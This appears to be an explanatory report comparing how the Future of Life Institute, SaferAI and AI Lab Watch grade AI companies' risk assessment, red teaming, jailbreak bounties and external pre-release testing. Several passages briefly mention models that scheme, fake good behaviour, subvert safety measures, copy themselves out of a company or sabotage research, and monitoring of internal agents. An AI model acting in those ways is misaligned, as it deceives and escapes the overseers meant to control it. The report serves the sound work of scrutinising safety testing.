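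Bug bounties count mainly if they reward people for finding flaws in a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks. Anthropic's private programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and, like OpenAI's biology bounty, requires a non-disclosure agreement. Google's programme is open to almost anyone, pays up to $20,000, and lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw as long as they give notice. It is therefore the most likely of the three to lead to public findings.

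Meta's bounty covers privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data, and Meta had not updated it since releasing Muse Spark. The institute's list of company highlights includes Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the evidence in the institute's own sheet doesn't support that.

The table summarises the sheets, leaving out uplift trials and independent review because the institute found neither for any of these models.

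| Company and model | Dangerous-capability tests | Elicitation methods disclosed | Outside testers before release | Bounty for model behaviour | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | All five areas | Computing time, tools, helpful-only model | One named | Private | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | All but manipulation | Computing time, tools, helpful-only model, open-ended probing | Seven named | By invitation or application | C+ |
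| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five areas | Computing time; others from an earlier model's report | Three named | Open | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | All but manipulation | Computing time, tools, context management, helpful-only model | Eight named | Privacy and security flaws only | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | All but automated AI research | Model without safeguards | None specified | Excludes model behaviour | D- |
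| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None tied to risk | None | None, according to Z.ai | None found | F |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None mentioned | None | None mentioned | None found | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None mentioned | None | None mentioned | None found | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned | None | None mentioned | None found | F |

### How the evidence relates to the grades

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+, but the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads the domain because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied outside testers. The institute publishes only letter grades for domains, so readers can't tell how large the lead is. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for automated research, scheming and misalignment, while another complained of its "minimal external footprint". Google DeepMind reported its results in less detail than the other two. The averaged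 grades don't show these differences. Anthropic and OpenAI had each received a B in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

Meta's D+ is harder to explain from the evidence. Meta named more outside testers than any other company and disclosed about as much on elicitation as OpenAI, yet it scored a full letter lower. The scale defines a D as "weak validity and elicitation" and no external review, which doesn't match the evidence listed for Meta. Reviewers may have thought the tests themselves were worse, or marked Meta down for the risks it reported. The institute's commentary mentions only the missing manipulation tests, so outsiders can't tell why Meta scored lower.

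The four failing companies disclosed almost nothing about testing for severe risks. Three of them are Chinese, and the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they don't judge those companies only by American and European practices. China requires security assessments before some AI services launch, but the institute found no binding national rule on assessing frontier risks. A Shanghai draft standard lists dangerous capabilities that developers might test for, including self-replication and help with biological weapons. A Chinese company that had run such tests without publishing them would get the same F as one that had run none.

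A company can get a low grade in this domain even if its model resists attacks well. On the HarmBench test of resistance to jailbreaks, a newer Qwen model from Alibaba scored 0.99 out of 1, level with GPT-5.5, while Mistral's flagship scored 0.47. Alibaba and Mistral both got an F for Risk Assessment. Alibaba's model did well when other people tested it, but the company had not shown that it looked for dangerous capabilities before release.

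Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Customers can download its models, adjust them and add the safeguards they need, and Mistral sees independent scrutiny of open models as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Open weights let outsiders run tests that would need a closed company's permission. But this scrutiny comes after release, when Mistral can no longer recall every copy and users can remove the safeguards, so testing before release is more important for an open model. Mistral could have published its own test results along with the weights.

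### External testing at four companies

The survey adds more to what companies had published about external pre-deployment testing than about any other topic. To assess testers' independence, the institute considers their affiliation, freedom to choose methods, control over access, and freedom to publish. In this edition, it also asked companies to distinguish between financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency, so that it could record all outside testing and assess its independence separately.

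The four companies that described such testing disclosed very different things.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named testers | Britain's AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, and the American and British government institutes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design |
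| Subjects | Hacking, misalignment | Biology, hacking, scheming, jailbreaks | Weapons, loss of control, hacking, manipulation | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, loss of control, hacking, biology |
| Deepest access disclosed | Unreleased version with full chain of thought | Helpful-only model, with chain of thought where needed | Model without the filters relevant to the tester's field | Helpful-only model |
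| Longest continuous access | Not disclosed | Over two weeks, up to three | Over two weeks, up to three | Not disclosed |
| Payment | Not disclosed | Offered to all, declined by some | Paid | Not disclosed |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | Approval needed for results from before release | Google publishes its own summary | Not disclosed |
| Finished before broad internal use | Not disclosed | No | Not disclosed | Yes |

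The number of testers is a poor guide to how much testing took place. OpenAI's entry in the grading sheet also includes METR, which had early access to GPT-5.5 but decided not to evaluate it directly because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment of automated research and loss of control. Google DeepMind named four subjects and three firms, which it described as part of a larger group, but didn't say which firm tested which subject. Readers therefore can't tell which of the three, if any, tested whether the model would help with weapons.

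Four of Meta's eight firms (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) worked on biosecurity. According to Meta, their work included threat modelling, experimental design and testing, and "the interpretation and validation of evaluation results". Validating results comes closer to independent review than anything else in the sheets. But Meta listed the four firms together, so those that validated the results may also have helped design the experiments, which would mean they were partly checking their own work. The institute recorded no independent review at Meta.

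Anthropic's one named tester, Britain's AI Security Institute, had good access. It received a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 for hacking tests and an unreleased version for studying behaviour related to misalignment. In the second study, it could run the model with and without reasoning and read the full chain of thought. The criticism that Anthropic had little external testing is therefore fair about the breadth of the testing, since the institute's work didn't cover biological risk, but not about its depth. In biology, the sheets mention one outside partner, Dyno Therapeutics, for a single evaluation.

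The survey has five levels of technical access for testers. The first is the ordinary product with its filters on, the second is a version with the filters off, and the third is a helpful-only model. At the fourth level, testers can fine-tune the model without safety checks, and at the fifth they can read and change its internal activations or weights. OpenAI and Meta reported the third level and Google DeepMind the second. At the second level, the model may still refuse a request, which can hide an ability that a helpful-only version would reveal. No company reported the fourth or fifth level, although the EU's code of practice lists access to activations as an example of adequate access.

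OpenAI also gave the British institute non-public material about its safeguards, including prototypes, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the chains of thought of the models that do the monitoring. Testers with this information can look for weak points directly instead of guessing how the defences work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let outside testers run more queries than ordinary customers can, but still capped the number.

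OpenAI gave the most detailed answer about financial ties to testers. It listed only the American and British government institutes and METR as having none. It listed Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among testers without governance ties, but not among those without financial ties. METR didn't evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, so the two government institutes were the only testers of that model that OpenAI described as financially independent. OpenAI also gives testers free use of its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive. In a 2025 blog post, OpenAI stated that payment never depends on results, and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute the same about its own payments.

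The institute counts these payments as a constraint on independence. This standard is stricter than the Illinois audit law the institute summarises in the same sheets, which lets a developer pay its auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the outcome. Serious testing takes skilled people several weeks, and someone has to pay them. Anthropic and Meta may be the more worrying cases, because readers don't know whether they paid their testers. The institute criticises not only the companies that disclosed payments but also others for limited disclosure.

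Publication rights vary as much as payment. Anthropic lets its testers publish after it reviews and possibly redacts the text. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about tests on the released model, but a non-disclosure agreement covers results from before release. OpenAI pointed out that METR had reported making no changes to its conclusions after one pre-publication review. Google DeepMind reported only that it publishes its own high-level summary, over which it has the final say. Readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro documents therefore learn what Google chose to share, with no indication that the testers could correct it publicly.

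OpenAI's outside tests ended only after broad internal use of the model. This timing matters because, as OpenAI told the institute, strong hacking ability makes internal use a risk in itself. A model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research might succeed. OpenAI also said it monitors its internal coding agents with another model, which reads their full conversations and raises alerts. Monitoring can catch bad behaviour as it happens, but earlier outside tests could have warned the company before its staff relied on the model.

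The institute's summary describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether its outside tests finished before broad internal use, but the institute's own sheet records Meta's answer that its tests did. Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about this. Yet only OpenAI received a recommendation to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, although Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's outside tests may have finished just as late.

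## How does SaferAI rate companies' red-teaming commitments?

SaferAI scores the promises companies make in their safety frameworks, so a company can earn points for committing to red-team its future models before it has tested any of them. The Future of Life Institute's panel has to disregard these promises when it grades Risk Assessment.

### Scoring a promise instead of a report

SaferAI leaves out system cards and other reports partly because a company may have dropped a practice since reporting it. As an example, Stelling and colleagues give the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic researchers described in 2022, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. SaferAI also wanted to avoid favouring large companies, which publish more.

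SaferAI scores firm promises ("we will") higher than hedged ones ("we may consider"). In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores on several criteria for outside checks.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. It had said it would update its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, through red teaming and revised threat models. In the next version of its framework, it said only that it may update the case if monitoring after release makes this necessary. As a result, it lost credit for monitoring its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company can change its wording without changing what it does, but they still record the change in the promise.

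SaferAI's scorers read only the companies' frameworks, so they can judge only how well a company describes a measure. The wording of the scale can suggest that it measures practice, because SaferAI's definitions refer to "implementation". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) says a score of 100% means that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion.

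### The four parts and the scale

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), in which SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and his colleagues adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI divides the criteria into four parts, each worth 25% of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers. It includes known risks from the research literature, open-ended red teaming, and risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm.
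- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and the tests that show whether these still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the company.

SaferAI scores each of the 65 criteria at one of seven levels.

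| Score | Evidence needed in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A minimal reference that shows awareness but gives almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign of planning, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with decent information but important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

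SaferAI uses these levels for every criterion and has no separate rule for what a red-teaming promise needs to reach 25% or 50%. The scorers compare the framework with a short checklist for the criterion and choose the level that fits best. For each score, they publish the passages they relied on, their reasons, and usually a suggestion for improvement.

### Open-ended red teaming

Most testing described in system cards starts with a known danger, such as help with a biological weapon. In open-ended red teaming, testers may find a new kind of danger or a new route to a known one. SaferAI gives the example of a model that can handle longer inputs, so it learns new tasks better from what a user gives it, which could change the risk it poses.

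The criterion makes up 20% of risk identification, and therefore 5% of the total score. Internal red teaming accounts for 70% of it and third-party red teaming for 30%. The checklists for the two are almost identical:

1. The company commits to a process, before deployment, that is dedicated to finding unknown risks from the model.
2. It specifies the resources, time and access that the red team will get, and justifies why they are adequate.
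3. It specifies the expertise needed to identify hazards, and explains why its red team has it.

Unlike the Stanford index, SaferAI gives credit for the time that testers get, but only as a term set in advance.

No company has scored above 10% on either half of the criterion, so there are no examples of what SaferAI would give a higher score. Judging by its general scale, a clear promise with few details might earn 25%, and a structured process with some gaps might earn 50%.

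Stelling and colleagues note that researchers have published methods for open-ended red teaming, so the low scores don't mean it is impossible. They also note that the framework behind their criteria cites OpenAI's GPT-4o model card as a foundation for structured exploration of hazards. OpenAI's first safety framework included a workstream dedicated to finding new categories of risk. OpenAI later removed the workstream, and Stelling and colleagues say that keeping it would have raised the company's score for risk identification.

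### Other criteria that involve red teaming

A company can score 0% for open-ended red teaming even if it has committed to other red teaming. In the version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic committed to red teaming that would show whether attackers with realistic resources could consistently get dangerous help from its models. This commitment earned no credit under the open-ended criterion because the red teaming tests for a known danger, but it helped Anthropic score 50% on a criterion about defining how strong safeguards must be.

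The table lists the criteria most relevant to red teaming and related testing. The last column gives each criterion's share of the total score, calculated by multiplying the published weights.

| Criterion | What SaferAI looks for | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming, internal | A dedicated process, with adequate resources and expertise | 3.5% |
| Open-ended red teaming, third parties | The same, by outsiders | 1.5% |
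| Use of red-team findings | New risks found by red teamers lead to new risk modelling | 0.6% |
| Safeguard threshold, in words | A clear standard that safeguards against misuse must meet | 0.9% |
| Safeguard threshold, in numbers | A measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | 0.9% |
| Elicitation | Reasons to believe that tests match the efforts of likely attackers | 1.5% |
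| Outside vetting of capability tests | Independent review of the test methods | 0.75% |
| Outside replication of capability tests | Outsiders repeat the tests or run them for the company | 0.75% |
| Outside vetting of safeguard tests | Independent review of the test methods | 1.5% |
| Outside replication of safeguard tests | Outsiders repeat the tests or run them for the company | 1.5% |
| Outside verification of safeguards | External red teaming or similar proof that safeguards are strong enough | Up to 4.4% |
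| Sharing of results | Public results, and notice to authorities when a model reaches a danger threshold | 1.1% |
| Non-interference | Outside testers may write their reports independently | 0.2% |
| New risks after release | A process for finding them, and another for adding them to risk models | 1.25% |
| External audit | Outside review of risks, controls and compliance with the framework | 2.5% |

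SaferAI averages two scores for a company's safeguards, one for how precisely the company defines them and one for its proof that they are sufficient. If the company's score for outside verification of the safeguards is higher than this average, SaferAI uses that score instead. A company with excellent external red teaming could therefore get full credit for the three criteria as a group even if it described its safeguards poorly.

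So far, the rule has not raised any company's total. OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% for outside verification, and Anthropic scored 10%. All three had higher averages on the other two criteria, at 40% for OpenAI and Anthropic and 30% for G42.

The non-interference criterion covers a developer's power to control what testers publish, which is one of the main limits on outside testing. All 12 companies scored 0%. The criterion has so little weight that a company that gave its testers complete freedom to publish would gain less than a fifth of a point. SaferAI gives external audit more than ten times as much weight, and also gives some credit for red teaming under that criterion. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored 25% on it for its references to independent security tests and red teaming with outside parties.

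### Amazon's score, step by step

Amazon has the highest score for open-ended red teaming, at only 10%. The evidence is a short passage in its framework about a "strong network of internal and external red teamers", some of them experts in the relevant dangers. Amazon describes them as "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities" and says they help it identify and implement mitigations.

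The scorers took this as a sign that Amazon understands red teamers can discover something new, but they found no explicit commitment to a process for identifying unknown risks. They wrote that to score higher, Amazon should make that commitment and describe the team's methods and expertise. Amazon received 10% on both halves of the criterion because the passage mentions both internal and external red teamers.

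The weights turn these two scores into half a point:

1. Open-ended red teaming: (70% × 10%) + (30% × 10%) = 10%.
2. Contribution to the risk identification score: 20% × 10% = 2 percentage points, out of Amazon's 11% for that part.
3. Contribution to the total: 25% × 2 = 0.5 percentage points, out of Amazon's 18%.

If Amazon had earned 90% on both halves, it would have gained another 4 points, for a total of about 22%. That is above Google DeepMind's 20% and roughly level with Meta's score. A company could therefore move up several places by publishing a page or two of detailed promises, even if its red teamers worked the same way as before.

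SaferAI gave the same passage 0% under the criterion on using red-team findings, because Amazon had stated that its red teamers' insights lead to mitigations, but not that they lead to new risk modelling. SaferAI reads frameworks literally. Someone at Amazon presumably thinks about how a newly discovered capability could cause harm before choosing a mitigation, but Amazon hadn't written that down.

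### The scores by company

Stelling and colleagues published the scores below in December 2025 and revised their paper in March 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so its current scores may differ. The table shows the overall score and five of the testing criteria.

| Company | Overall | Open-ended red teaming | Elicitation | Outside replication of capability tests | Outside replication of safeguard tests | Outside verification of safeguards |
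|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 90% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
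| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The paper has some small inconsistencies. Several overall scores are one point higher in its detailed score table than elsewhere in the paper, including Anthropic's, at 35%. In the discussion, four companies get some credit for identifying unknown risks, but in the table only Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA do. G42 and NVIDIA each got 10% for internal red teaming and 0% for third-party red teaming, which combine to 7%. NVIDIA got its credit for stating that it may test for "emerging risks".

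G42 ranks third, but SaferAI helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose more than once. G42's score is therefore weaker evidence of how a company compares when it writes its framework without that help. This doesn't prove that Stelling and colleagues favoured G42, since a company that takes advice from its assessor is likely to cover more of the assessor's criteria even without favouritism.

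Elicitation is the only column with high scores. OpenAI received 90% for describing several strategies in detail, and Anthropic and Microsoft received 75% for recognising that their tests should match what real attackers could do. The score doesn't depend on what happens in a particular test, so OpenAI would keep its 90% even though it didn't use task-specific fine-tuning in its tests of GPT-5.5.

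Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would score 51% overall, but only 10% for open-ended red teaming. A company could improve considerably on most other subjects by copying a competitor, but to score above 10% on open-ended red teaming, it would have to make a commitment that none of the 12 companies has made.

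The list includes only companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework and then did so. Six others, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), made the same promise but hadn't published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. They received no score, which looks better in a ranking than Cohere's 8%, even though Cohere published a framework that outsiders could criticise.

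### How the 2024 ratings differed

SaferAI launched its ratings in October 2024. Campos told TIME that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments did such assessments themselves (*Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). A grade above 4 out of 5 meant "strong" risk management. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, every company was still far from that level.

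The most important difference for red teaming was that in 2024 a company could still get credit for testing it had done and reported. A company's 2024 grade therefore can't be converted into a percentage and compared with its later score, because the score could be lower only because SaferAI had stopped counting some of the evidence.

SaferAI has changed its newer method less, but some details have changed. The version that the Future of Life Institute (2025) printed in its July 2025 edition split internal open-ended red teaming into methodology (including resources, time and access), weighted at 70%, and expertise, weighted at 30%. OpenAI scored 10% for expertise, which gave it 3% for internal red teaming. Stelling and colleagues combined the two items into one and gave OpenAI 0%.

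### How the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's work

In that July 2025 edition, the institute's reviewers could see SaferAI's criteria, weights and percentage scores for five companies. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) organised written evidence under the same headings, next to the matching measures from the EU's code of practice. Reviewers could then read what each company had committed to and form their own opinions.

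That opinion could differ from SaferAI's on unknown risks, for example. The institute's sheet described Meta's workshops, where experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes, for which Meta then designs tests. A reviewer might reasonably treat this as a process for finding unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0% for open-ended red teaming, but they credited the workshops under the criterion on new risks after release, where Meta scored higher than any other company.

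In the July 2026 edition, the four indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain have the same names as SaferAI's four parts. The panel doesn't have to use SaferAI's weights, however, so open-ended red teaming, which SaferAI weights at 5%, might strongly influence one reviewer's grade and have no effect on another's.

Anthropic received a B- for the domain, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba and Z.ai each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek had published no framework at all, so reviewers using SaferAI's method would have nothing to score. The institute says the ratings of all three largely reflect Chinese regulation, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek's grade was lower than the other two.

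Anthropic's B- looks far more generous than SaferAI's 34%, partly because SaferAI measures companies against an ideal taken from industries with decades of experience in managing risk. Stelling and colleagues expected low scores against that standard. The two assessments also cover different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework Anthropic adopted in May 2025, while the institute's panel graded the company after Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

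## What did AI Lab Watch look for in companies' testing?

SaferAI doesn't consider system cards in its current ratings, but Zach Stein-Perlman read system cards closely for AI Lab Watch. He wanted to know whether a company's tests were good enough to reveal a dangerous model, and whether the results justified the company's conclusions.

### From the first scorecard to the second

Stein-Perlman (2024) announced the site on 30 April in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describing it as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". He had listed actions that would make AI development safer and scored companies on them, in categories that included risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance and alignment research.

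He originally wanted public attention for the project, but realised some weeks before the launch that he wasn't on track to get it. He told a commenter that a version for the public would need a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts scoring by a set process. The Future of Life Institute's index, which has a panel and a published grading scale, comes closer to that.

Stein-Perlman also asked the companies for evidence. He asked several whether outsiders could test models for dangerous capabilities before release, specifying that he meant independent experts in drawing out what a model can do and didn't "just mean using external red-teamers". As he recounts in *Questions for labs*, he gave the companies a week, and the only person who replied answered none of the questions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent corrections, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from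 45 to 48.

In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one, and *I made a new safety scorecard* explains that he redid the content from scratch. Anthropic scored 27% on the new version that July, down from 48% on the old one. The two versions used different criteria, so the drop isn't evidence that the company got worse.

The new version had seven categories, which Stein-Perlman weighted by importance and by how much their criteria could reveal about a company. The table shows how the weights produced Anthropic's total; the last column is the product of the two before it.

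| Category | Weight | Anthropic, July 2025 | Points towards total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |
| Total | 100% | | 27 |

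The overall scores are simple to calculate, but they depend on one person's opinion. Stein-Perlman called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". His weights also reflect what he feared most. He weighted preventing scheming nearly twice as heavily as preventing misuse by people. A scheming model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power.

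### What he counted as good testing

Under risk assessment, he wanted companies to run dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift experiments, and to prepare to check how models would behave when the stakes were high. His 2024 post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* set out more detailed standards. They show what he thought a good test report should contain, though they aren't a marking scheme for the 2025 scorecard.

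Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, thought companies should test for every major danger. He listed four: acting autonomously, scheming or recognizing that it is being tested, hacking, and helping with biological weapons. He was less sure about manipulation, and thought it more useful to test whether a model can build trust and deceive someone than whether it can shift political opinions. He also wanted companies to test AI research ability, as an early warning that models might soon speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

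His most technical demands concerned elicitation. He wanted testers to use a helpful-only model with no filters, trained to follow instructions and use tools. They should let it reason in writing, usually give it a web browser and a way to run code, and allow many attempts where a real attacker would have them. They should also read the transcripts for failures that have little to do with the model's ability, such as a broken tool, and either fix these or report how common they are.

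A model's test results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that lets it work through a task in many steps. Stein-Perlman didn't insist that companies publish theirs. A company could instead run the same model with the best open-source scaffolding, or on a public test of real software problems such as SWE-bench, and show that its own setup did at least as well. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the elicitation without seeing how it worked.

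Stein-Perlman treated extra training on tasks similar to the test as a bonus. A commenter objected that it was a key part of adequate testing, since models often need it to perform their best on a task. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.5 without such training, an omission that would make the tests inadequate by the commenter's standard but not by Stein-Perlman's.

AI Lab Watch asked companies to publish their results, methods and test questions, unless publishing them would be dangerous. In that case, a company should publish a small subset and offer to share more with governments, auditors and other developers. This handles secret tests about weapons better than the Stanford index's reproducibility rule does, because a company that keeps some questions private can still score well.

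AI Lab Watch wanted companies to give outside evaluators, before release, at least a helpful-only model without filters that was almost as capable as the final version, and to let them publish freely. Stein-Perlman named the British and American government institutes, METR and Apollo Research as the groups to invite. Google DeepMind's outside tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro would not have met the standard for either access or publication.

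He wanted the timing of tests to depend on the danger, with tests for scheming before a company uses a model internally and tests for misuse before it releases the model to the public. He suggested repeating tests about every three months, because users and companies keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

Finally, a company should state in advance what score would indicate a dangerous ability, with a margin for error. Without such a threshold, it can explain away any result. He thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all doing poorly at this in 2024.

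He acknowledged a large gap in the standards, which do little to measure whether a particular test is any good. "One good eval is better than lots of bad evals," he wrote, but he hadn't worked out which ones were good.

### The last scores

These are the July 2025 scores for risk assessment and the last ones that Stein-Perlman published.

| Company | July 2025 | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 44% |
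| OpenAI | 32% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 29% |
| Meta | 1% | 6% |
| xAI | 1% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |

Even the highest-scoring company earned less than half the available credit. The order of the top three had also changed since 2024, when Stein-Perlman tentatively ranked Google DeepMind's testing first, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. At the time, he thought DeepMind was the best of the three at covering the dangers and reporting its results, but the worst at giving outsiders access before release.

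xAI's small rise fits a change he described elsewhere. In May he wrote that the company did no dangerous-capability evaluations, and by late August it was among the companies saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. In July he had given xAI 28% for sharing information on risks and 1% for risk assessment, so he clearly didn't treat openness as a substitute for testing.

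### AI Safety Claims: do the results support the conclusion?

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine companies' reasoning directly, because a percentage can't show where that reasoning goes wrong. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he called it "approximately the only analysis" of its kind that he knew of. He developed the argument in a post from the same year, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

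His analysis of OpenAI's o3 shows the method. OpenAI had concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so they had not yet crossed its "high risk" threshold, which would have called for stronger safeguards.

The evidence came from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning it could barely distinguish between strong models any more. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

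OpenAI didn't explain how it got from those scores to a conclusion about real-world help for novices, or what result would have changed its mind. There may have been a good explanation. For example, someone who gets expert answers to written questions may still lack the manual skill to grow a virus. But OpenAI didn't make that argument, so nobody could check it.

Stein-Perlman also wrote that the results "seem to suggest" o3 had dangerous abilities. This claim is weaker than the rest of his analysis, because the gap between written tests and laboratory work undermines his inference as well as OpenAI's. His more cautious point, that the results didn't rule out such abilities, is hard to dispute.

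No company answered him in the comments on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Within about three months, according to his August 2025 follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their position. They now accepted that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, but argued that their safeguards would prevent this. Nothing shows that his criticism caused the change, but the companies' safety claims now depended on tests of their safeguards rather than tests of what their models could do.

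His complaint about Google DeepMind centred on red teaming. The company reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests related to chemical, biological and other weapons, but did not compare them with human performance. Its case for safety seemed to rest instead on open-ended red teaming, in which the model did not "consistently or completely" help testers through the key stages of making a weapon. DeepMind gave no details of that work, so readers could not assess the expert judgement behind it.

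He also collected cases in which better elicitation changed a result:

- Meta concluded from its own hacking tests that its models were far from dangerous. Google researchers then let a model use tools and reason in writing, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the figure was about 0.72.
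- Anthropic measured 21% for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had got 51% from the same model on the same part.

Stein-Perlman called examples like these "cherry-picked" because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that weak elicitation can hide a great deal, but not how often it does. The better score showed that Meta's argument for its model's safety was invalid, without establishing that the model was dangerous.

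The Anthropic case is the least certain. The company stated in its report that "internal infrastructural differences" meant its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that the main difference was worse elicitation, but he conceded that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. Anthropic could have resolved the uncertainty by explaining the difference.

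### What one expert can and can't do

One person who reads every company's reports can notice things that a panel working from summaries would probably miss. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one biology test was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models used the test again without mentioning this. He also applied one set of priorities to all seven companies, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers may each weigh the same evidence differently.

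But his mistakes went straight into his published assessments. In 2024 he credited Anthropic with letting its models reason in writing during tests, partly because of conversations with its staff. Anthropic later disclosed that some of its tests had not allowed this. He also accused the company of ignoring a threshold in its safety policy, then withdrew the charge because he had misread an ambiguous passage. He corrected both errors publicly, but a second scorer might have caught them earlier.

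Stein-Perlman also had private information that readers couldn't check. He had heard that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro at least ten attempts at its hacking challenges, although the system card didn't mention it. An expert with such contacts can understand a test better than the public can. When he had only public evidence, he sometimes distrusted the result. He shared a commenter's impression that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic, but found no objective criteria that would reflect it.

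Under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed "a lot of real info" and were much better than any existing substitute. Another commenter asked what a score of 37%, 50% or 100% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. The numbers are easiest to defend as a guide to where he saw large differences, such as between Anthropic's 44% and Microsoft's 1%. The gap between OpenAI's 34% and Google DeepMind's 29% could easily depend on a few close judgments.

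The project also depended on his time. At the launch in 2024, he was spending most of it on the site and warned that he might mostly drop the project, depending on the feedback. In the September 2025 notice, he gave no reason for stopping, adding only that he "may return or hand it off to someone else in the future." The newsletter directory Reletter also dates his last issue to September 2025.

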